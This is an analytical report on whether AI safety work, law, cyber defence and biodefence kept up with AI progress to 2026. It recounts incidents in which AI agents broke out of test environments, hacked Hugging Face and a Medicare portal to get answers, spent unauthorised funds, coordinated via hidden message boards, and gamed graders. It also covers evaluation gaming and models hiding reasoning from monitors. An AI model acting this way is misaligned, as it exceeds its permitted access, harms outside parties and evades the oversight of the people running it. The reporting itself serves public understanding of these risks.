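The supply of computing power is growing at a fast but fairly steady rate. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that this capacity grew 4.6 times while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. The same amount of raw power therefore supports almost 1.8 times as much work by agents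 as a year earlier, and some of that work is AI research.

Kaplan writes that most of the recent growth in capability has come from algorithms. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated how many operations they took. This fits METR's finding that training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. Acceleration that comes from algorithms is also harder to detect from outside, because better algorithms, unlike data centres, don't show up in satellite photographs.

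Researchers still need compute to test their ideas for those algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of compute could limit how much AI speeds up research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR has so far found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Telling self-improvement from catching up

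There is strong evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024. There is fairly good evidence, on different measures, that progress at Anthropic and OpenAI sped up again in late 2025 or 2026, and weaker evidence that the whole industry did. AI probably caused part of this second acceleration, but the best estimate of AI's contribution depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Nobody has shown a similar acceleration in work that requires judgment, such as choosing which research to pursue.

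The next year or so should help distinguish the explanations. If Anthropic and OpenAI were mainly catching up, their progress should settle at a new steady rate, or slow down once they have used up the backlog. If AI is increasingly driving its own improvement, their rate of progress should keep rising, and Google's rate should start to rise too. If Anthropic's index grows at 1.9 times the old rate for another year, that would fit the first explanation. Growth at three or four times the old rate, without a matching surge in compute, would be hard to explain except by self-improvement.

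Waiting for that answer leaves less time to act on it, but companies could produce better evidence sooner. They could measure loss on the same unseen text and report it per character, so that models that split text into different tokens could be compared. They could also randomly assign some research teams the newest internal model and others a year-old one. If the teams with the newer model found algorithmic improvements much faster, rather than just writing more code, that would be direct evidence that better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors.

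## Whether safety research and law kept up, 2022 to 2026

If AI progress has sped up since 2024, safety research and law had to speed up too to avoid falling further behind. Whether they did depends partly on what "kept up" means. It could mean that companies, researchers and governments do more safety work than they did in 2022, that people now counter a new danger sooner after it appears, or that protection is good enough for the AI systems in use today.

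Suppose a town doubles its number of firefighters while its number of houses grows tenfold. The town is doing more for fire safety, but each firefighter has five times as many houses to protect. Neither figure shows whether the town has enough firefighters. They may still reach every fire in time, or there may have been too few from the start.

### More safety work than in 2022

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 300 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2022, and about 100 on other safety work such as policy. It estimates that by 2025 these numbers had grown to about 600 and 500. The field is still small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

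The technical safety workforce grew by about 26 percent a year, while AI companies' resources grew much faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, making it about 17 times as large. At that rate of workforce growth, the number of technical safety researchers worldwide grew by a factor of 1.6 over the same two years, so OpenAI's computing power per safety researcher worldwide rose about tenfold. This comparison is rough because about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving customers, and safety researchers now have AI to help them too.

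Outsiders don't know how much computing power goes to safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team that would work out how to align superintelligence, but it dissolved the team in May 2024. Figures for how much computing power protection takes are rare, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new security controls add an average of 20 percent to what some parts of OpenAI's training need.

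Grants to outside researchers are small in comparison. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power just to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face.

Companies and governments have also created safety policies and institutes that didn't exist in 2022. In September 2023, Anthropic published a framework that sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards a model with those capabilities needs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within a year. The UK government opened an institute to test AI in November 2023, and other countries have since opened their own.

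By all these counts, people do much more safety work than they did in 2022. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that this work is not keeping pace with companies' deployment of AI.

### What tests can show

In 2022 most researchers in interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside, examined small models. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) described millions of concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, which customers were already using. The researchers could change the model's behaviour by strengthening one of these concepts.

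Investigators could also read the written reasoning of newer models, whereas in 2022 they would usually have seen only a model's actions. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. In its written reasoning, the agent questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

This evidence may become less useful. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that future models may learn to leave things out of their written reasoning or hide them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has already found a substantial decline in how much the reasoning of its Astra model can reveal about possible misbehaviour, so one of the best new tools for monitoring AI has become less effective as models have grown more capable.

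The second International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026 and had more than 100 expert authors (Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks, and safeguards*). It found that tests before release also don't always predict how a model will behave in real use (CADE, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*). One reason is that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, which BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls evaluation gaming. Safeguards are improving, but heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that people can still get round them, for instance by planting instructions in text that a model reads.

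Even a perfectly realistic test proves little when a company runs agents on a huge scale. If testers see no serious failure in $n$ independent runs, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. After ten thousand clean runs, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures in a billion runs. In 2026, OpenAI had billions of runs to review when it searched its records for past misbehaviour. A company that runs ten times as many agents needs about ten times as much testing to be equally sure that none of them will fail badly, unless researchers can explain why a model behaves well.

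Companies can also look for failures after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a reasoning model to study users' responses, identify when another model has done something wrong, and diagnose the cause. But this method depends on users noticing the fault, and OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 began in internal runs, where there were no customers to report a problem.

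### Promises that companies weakened

A safety framework matters most when a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Early frameworks generally committed the company to pause in that case. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some companies now make pausing conditional on what their competitors do.

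There is a reasonable argument for that condition. If only the most careful company pauses, less careful ones take the lead, and the total risk may rise. But if every company waits for the others, nobody pauses. The pledge then gives the least protection during a race, when the need for it is greatest. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

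OpenAI last updated its framework in April 2025 and plans to revise it, according to MTS's *OpenAI paces the frontier*. In July 2026, experts told Nolan that the models behind the Hugging Face attack may already have crossed the framework's red lines (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of safety work, but it removes the team whose main job was to look for catastrophic risks.

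In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its index, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest for "existential safety", which covers companies' plans for preventing the worst outcomes from advanced AI. Two companies received a D+ in this category, one a D and the other six an F.

The 2024 index covered six companies. Anthropic also came first that year, with a C, and the others received a D+ or lower, according to the forum post *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The top grade has therefore barely moved, although companies now do far more safety work. The panel grades companies against an absolute standard, so the grades indicate whether protection is sufficient, not how much effort companies make. The institute published the 2023 open letter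 calling for a pause, and its choice of criteria may favour caution. Still, the panel had finished collecting evidence by 3 June 2026, before the worst known incidents of that year.

### What OpenAI's agents did, and when people found out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It had turned off some of the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The test environment, ExploitGym, had no direct connection to the internet, but OpenAI (2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied its software packages, and used the flaw to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them.

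Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later found that its training may have encouraged this behaviour. In one training run, an agent exploited a flaw to copy the answer to its task, and the scoring program rewarded it.

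OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, staff saw one agent using a software repository as a message board and other agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity linked to the same message board, but the staff on duty decided not to stop the test.

The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to a Reuters report cited in Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, largely with the help of its own AI, and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day, still unaware that its own models had carried out the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials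 and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told the public the next day, eight days after the break-in ended.

Other disclosures took much longer. In early September, researchers and journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

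On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for disclosing such behaviour and published its first six cases. In one case, a model in training left notes telling its future self to feel no obligation to be subservient. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model did this 27 times.

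By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June, but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An AI grader then marked some of the agent's answers correct, which could teach a model to do this again. In the most recent case, on 6 October, a grader tried to file fraudulent reports.

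Nineteen cases don't show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI decides what to publish and found many of the cases by searching old records. Anthropic and Meta have reported misbehavior too, saying that their models hacked real systems during tests.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses unusually detailed records released by the Australian government to show how an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, on 19 June. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

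Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September that OpenAI had taken "way too long". *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) gives the date he stated at the time, 18 July, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also puts the breach in June.

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took another 14 to make it public. Even if a law had required OpenAI to report the breach immediately, the public would still have waited more than two months. Most of the delay came before anyone knew about the breach. In October, METR also found gaps in the system OpenAI had been using to monitor its internal agents.

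The agent took no personal information from the Medicare portal, and the attack on Hugging Face did little damage. But these outcomes depended partly on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI's controls didn't stop them once they went beyond what their instructions allowed. Protection was therefore inadequate for the systems OpenAI was running internally in mid-2026.

The evidence about released models is less clear, because for the hacking test OpenAI had switched off safeguards that customers' models normally have. OpenAI has since cut models off from the live internet during training and testing, and it now monitors all such runs.

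### How long the laws took

The table compares the main AI laws with some of the events that made them seem necessary. It measures time from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when most legislators first became familiar with general-purpose AI.

| Date | Months since ChatGPT | Capability or incident | Law or government action |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | −19 | | European Commission proposes the AI Act |
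| March 2023 | 3 | GPT-4 | |
| October 2023 | 11 | | US order requires developers to report on the largest models |
| August 2024 | 20 | | AI Act becomes law |
| September 2024 | 22 | First reasoning model, o1 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 |
| August 2025 | 32 | GPT-5 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin |
| January 2026 | 37 | | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| June 2026 | 42 | Claude Fable 5; Medicare breach | US sets up a voluntary framework and restricts two Anthropic models |
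| July 2026 | 43 | Attack on Hugging Face | Illinois' governor signs SB 315 |
| August 2026 | 44 | | EU can enforce its duties for general-purpose models |
| January 2027 | 49 | | New York's RAISE Act and SB 315 take effect |

The European Union started early on its AI Act but took more than five years to get from proposal to enforcement. It has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

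In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order on AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

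SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, but these don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

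The first lasting rules for general-purpose AI took between 32 and 49 months from ChatGPT's release to come into force. The lag is shorter if counted from when legislators took up the problem. California's SB 53 took effect 23 months after a state senator introduced SB 1047, and the veto of that bill accounts for about half of that time.

The lag is still growing for agents that break into other people's computers. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events. SB 53, for example, counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web points out that agents filling a wiki with messages doesn't clearly count as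 either. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. If the law took effect at the end of that year, it would come about 18 months after the Medicare breach.

Governments can act much faster when they already have the powers they need. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on 1 July.

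In June President Trump also ordered a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is a licensing system in practice, although the order says it doesn't require a licence. The administration has refused to release information about how the framework works, so outsiders can't tell whether its quick decisions are good.

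### Whether earlier rules would have helped

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) that new technology often needs no new law because existing rules already apply, though some of those rules may cover too much or too little.

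The early AI rules give some support to the view that waiting was sensible. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during negotiations. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold.

But SB 53 uses the same threshold, so waiting didn't fix it. A company that has trained any model above the threshold must publish a framework, but the law's requirements for each new model don't apply to models below the threshold.

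SB 53 has weaker reporting requirements than the earlier bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested actions had demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophic harm, even if nobody was hurt. It might therefore have covered the attack on Hugging Face, if the models were above the threshold, whereas SB 53 doesn't cover it.

Legislators could have created a duty to report serious incidents in 2023, because such a duty doesn't require them to predict what AI will be able to do. Early rules would probably have missed some dangerous systems, but legislators could have changed the definitions later. Regulators would then have had several years of practice before agents began to attack outside systems.

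The argument for waiting is stronger for alignment research. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, and what has happened since fits that view. In 2022 models couldn't break out of a test environment, so nobody could study how or why a model would do so. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The reports on OpenAI's agents support this, because they describe failures that researchers can reproduce and try to prevent, such as rewards for successful cheating. Research on these failures may now be several times as productive as it would have been in 2022.

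People understand AI failures better once they find them, but they may find them later because agents now do much of their work where nobody is watching. The gap therefore hasn't necessarily narrowed. Two cases illustrate this change, though they can't establish a trend. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot launched in February 2023, it threatened some users, who noticed at once. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within about ten days. In 2026 OpenAI took up to eight weeks to discover that its agent had broken into a government website.

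The gap therefore appears to have widened between 2022 and mid-2026, mainly because companies gave agents more freedom before they could monitor them well. Companies may be able to narrow this part of the gap quickly, since monitoring depends on computing power and engineering they already have. Legislators will find it harder to catch up, because most of the laws now coming into force address problems they first noticed in 2023 or 2024.

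## Whether cyber defence can keep up

Programmers can fix a program in days, so cyber defence has a better chance than law of keeping pace with AI. But a fix doesn't protect a computer until its owner installs it, and many owners take months to do so or never do.

### From flaw to fix

Attackers and defenders both look for flaws in programs, mistakes that let outsiders do something the makers never intended. A defender who finds one reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who check the report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else. They then publish the fix, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. Attackers can succeed by finding the flaw before defenders do. They can also wait for the published fix, learn from it that the flaw exists, and attack computers that don't have the fix yet.

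AI helps both attackers and maintainers find software flaws. It also helps attackers turn those flaws into working attacks and maintainers draft repairs. Checking reports of flaws has sped up less. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites, give no verdict on a report until one of them has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. AI has also increased the number of reports, including bad ones. Between July and mid-October 2026, the team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

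Installing a security update is often the slowest step in fixing a flaw. A hospital may have to check that the update won't stop its scanners from working, and some old devices no longer get updates. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* examined 316,500 websites and found that only 30 percent ran a currently patched version of PHP. The most common version had lost support in November 2022.

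Fixes can be installed quickly when a few large companies run most of the affected computers. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a program for managing websites, fixed a flaw that attackers had reportedly been using for 64 days (webhosting.today, *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew*, 2026). Within 24 hours of the announcement, several more groups seemed to be using it (Censys, *The cPanel Situation Is…*). But the number of compromised addresses taking part in attacks then fell from 44,000 to 3,540 in three days, which webhosting.today (2026) considers consistent with the big hosting companies installing the fix.

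### What Mythos changed

The UK's AI Security Institute measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the security tasks a model can complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of tasks models complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. That is almost sixfold growth a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or less than threefold growth a year.

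The AI Security Institute's newer estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, but the institute has few human timings for its longest tasks. A separate study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the institute's trend. The institute said it was unclear whether this was a single jump or the start of faster growth.

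Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it to about 50 organisations through the Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) concluded that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than find them. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

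Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that the model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious, and that outside security firms checked a large share of them and found 90.6 percent of those to be real. One flaw, in a cryptography library that billions of devices use, could have let criminals run convincing fake banking sites. The maintainers have fixed it.

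Most of the other repairs took longer. By 22 May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to open-source maintainers, who had fixed only 97, or 6 percent, by the Cloud Security Alliance's count. Some of the reports were probably only days or weeks old, so maintainers hadn't necessarily ignored the rest. After five months Anthropic put the number of fixes at 421, but the security company VulnCheck found that the entries in Anthropic's public records didn't add up to that figure.

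The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to judge the project. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* partly supports him. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but couldn't tell how much better Mythos was at finding them. Glasswing's partners were also spending far more on looking for flaws, which alone would have turned up more of them.

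A jump in AI's ability to exploit software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers. Maintainers often have more possible flaws than they can fix, and a working exploit shows them which ones are urgent.

Quinn reports for the news site Digit that Mythos carried out long attacks on weakly protected simulated networks in the institute's tests, but the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that the latest models follow the long-term trend, with no sudden jump. But its example is a test of general programming, which is weak evidence about whether hacking ability jumped.

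### PHP2Shell, from report to attack

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. They had been there for more than a decade. A developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, but nobody could show that an attacker could use it. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, and the security team, which worked by consensus, couldn't agree on one. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure".

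According to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, the security company Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP on 30 July 2026. On 11 August Calif reported that an attack was possible, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. A third company, Wiz, sent its own report on 24 August. Fixing the problem became the PHP Foundation's top priority, and the maintainers planned to release the fix on 22 October. Meanwhile, they worked with the largest web hosts so the hosts could protect their servers before attackers learned of the flaws.

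On 17 October, before the planned release, somebody tried to use the flaws against one of Amazon's decoy servers, which exist to attract attackers. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. On 20 October, at about 15:00 UTC, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. The maintainers brought the release forward and published it at 13:40 UTC the next day (EconoTimes, *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff*, 2026). The fix had taken 71 days from Calif's report, but the maintainers released it less than 23 hours after the numbers appeared online.

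Some organisations restricted their own sites instead of waiting to be attacked. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to update at once or consider going offline, according to *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* (Heaton, 2026). *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (PHP Architect, 2026) describes governments across Europe taking servers offline.

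Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that the internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by that night. The fix spread far more slowly. After 12 hours, 199,000 of roughly 156 million PHP installations had it, or about 0.13 percent, according to figures in *Reputation Radar #17* (2026).

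Even so, little damage is known to have occurred in the first days. By 22 October, the security company Wordfence had confirmed no break-ins among the more than 5 million sites it protects. Two days later, a researcher published evidence of a successful attack, but on a decoy server. On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies three days to install the fix.

There may have been serious attacks on a smaller scale. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and entered a network with ties to the US government. That would fit Whittaker's view that the flaws were too hard for most attackers to use but not for the most skilled. The first fix was incomplete, and on 19 November the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, including one left over from it, according to Arghire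 (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*.

Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The lack of mass break-ins is weak evidence that it was, because the early work with large hosts and the emergency shutdowns probably prevented some. Luck also helped. In late October the security analyst Adrian Sanabria noted that none of the public attack programs seemed to work, though at least two security companies had kept working ones private.

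Amazon concludes that organisations should install urgent fixes within hours, not the 7 or 30 days that many allow themselves. Large web hosts can probably do that. But according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, PHP versions 8.1 and older get no official fix, so their users have to move to a newer version, which may break their programs. PHP is also built into old routers and storage devices that few people update. Sanabria considers these devices a low risk as long as outsiders can't reach them.

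### How much warning defenders get

Glasswing gave defenders a head start. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls this kind of head start an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). The buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Toner doubts that governments can keep a capability scarce for long, because the cost of matching an older model falls quickly, so she argues that they should use the buffer to prepare.

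Defenders have enough time if they can prepare before freely downloadable models reach the leading model's current level. Suppose the leading model can handle security tasks four times as long as the best downloadable model can. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 8 months, downloadable models will reach that level in 16 months. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they will reach it in 9.4 months. Defenders who need a year to prepare would have four months to spare in the first case and be almost three months late in the second.

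It is hard to say how long the buffer for Mythos lasted. Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, was released to the public nine weeks later, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. If those safeguards worked well, the buffer was longer than nine weeks, because most attackers would have to wait for a similar model without them. The buffer was shorter if GPT-5.5 was already as capable as Mythos, as some sceptics argue from its test scores. PHP's maintainers took slightly more than nine weeks to publish one difficult fix, and most users had not begun to install it by then.

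Open release lets anyone download a model and remove its safeguards, which can eliminate defenders' head start. Defenders get the model on the same day as attackers, but this helps only those who can find vulnerabilities, fix them and install the patches within days. Releasing a model in stages, as supporters of iterative deployment recommend, preserves some of the head start if defenders are among the first users.

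### When both sides invest more

AI makes searching for software flaws easier for both attackers and defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, argues that in many kinds of conflict, including the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has $N$ flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $p$. If defenders fix everything they find, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

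$$N\,p\,(1-p)$$

This number rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls to zero as both approach finding them all.

The result depends on installation. If owners install only a fraction $f$ of the fixes, the number of flaws an attacker can use against a typical computer becomes $N\,p\,(1-fp)$. For a program with 1,000 flaws, the numbers are:

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if owners install every fix | Usable flaws if owners install half |
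|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 90% | 90 | 495 |
| 100% | 0 | 500 |

When owners install half the fixes or fewer, improvements in both sides' ability to find flaws never start to favour the defender. A bank that installs every update immediately may therefore become safer as AI improves, while a water utility that neglects updates becomes steadily easier to attack. If most hospitals and power companies are like the water utility, an attack could still do enormous harm even though the best-run companies have become safer.

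Both assumptions about the search are also too simple. Attackers and defenders with similar AI will tend to find the same flaws, as Calif, OpenAI and Wiz did within two weeks. That leaves fewer flaws that only attackers know, but also means defenders can't count on keeping a flaw secret while they repair it. Programmers also keep writing new code with new flaws, so neither side ever finishes searching.

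### Searching first and proving software safe

Defenders have one lasting advantage in that they can search a program for flaws before they release it. If a company runs the best available model on its code and fixes the flaws it finds, attackers with the same model should find little. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has argued that AI could eventually end *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. This is plausible for new software from companies that can afford thorough searches, but it depends on defenders having models at least as good as the attackers', which programmes like Glasswing aim to ensure.

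*Formal verification* could help defenders further by proving that a program has a stated property on every input the proof covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody tried. A separate program checks each step of the proof. If a proof rules out a whole class of flaw, defenders no longer have to find such flaws before attackers do.

Such proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). In some cases Claude found bugs and had to patch them before it could complete the proof.

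Each proof covers only the property it states, under the stated conditions. For example, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from one library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or mistakes unrelated to memory, such as letting the wrong person read a file. A proof about a library also can't stop an employee from giving away a password.

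Verification is therefore most promising for small, widely shared components, where one proof protects many programs. It will take longer to reach software as large as PHP, and it doesn't protect computers that still run old code. Even if PHP's maintainers proved their next version free of memory errors, a website still using the version that lost support in 2022 would be as easy to attack as before.

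## Whether biological defence can keep up

Biological defence takes longer to adapt than cyber defence. Copying a software fix costs almost nothing, but a vaccine has to pass trials, and then people have to make, ship and inject every dose. AI that speeds up research shortens only part of this delay.

### Vaccines and drugs

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. But Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. If design takes two of those days, an AI that designs vaccines instantly would shorten the whole process by less than 1 percent.

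Most of the remaining time went on testing and preparing to manufacture. Volunteers need weeks to develop immunity, and a large trial can't show that a vaccine works until enough unvaccinated volunteers have fallen ill. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to AI's uses in biological defence as to the threat from AI. AI could help a lot by picking better vaccine candidates, since every failed trial loses months, but it can't make volunteers develop immunity faster.

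Researchers developed COVID-19 vaccines quickly in 2020 partly because they had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which part of the virus to target. By contrast, HIV's genetic sequence has been known since 1985, and there is still no vaccine. An unfamiliar or engineered pathogen could be closer to the HIV case.

In 2021 the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new threat, less than a third of the time COVID-19 vaccines took. The plan is to do much of the slow work in advance, by developing prototype vaccines for each family of viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready. This costs money before anyone knows which disease it will be needed for.

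Vaccines also take time to reach people after they are authorised. At the end of 2021, more than a year after Britain authorised a vaccine, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Drugs can take longer to develop than vaccines. Doctors found within about five months that an old steroid saved lives, but American regulators didn't authorise Paxlovid, Pfizer's antiviral pill, until December 2021.

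### Detection and protective equipment

Suppose 100 people have caught a new disease when the 100 days begin, and infections double every week. If nothing slows the spread, about 2 million people will have caught it by day 100. If masks, cleaner air and other measures stretch the doubling time to three weeks, the figure is about 2,700. Even if a vaccine arrives on schedule, other defences therefore need to slow the spread until then.

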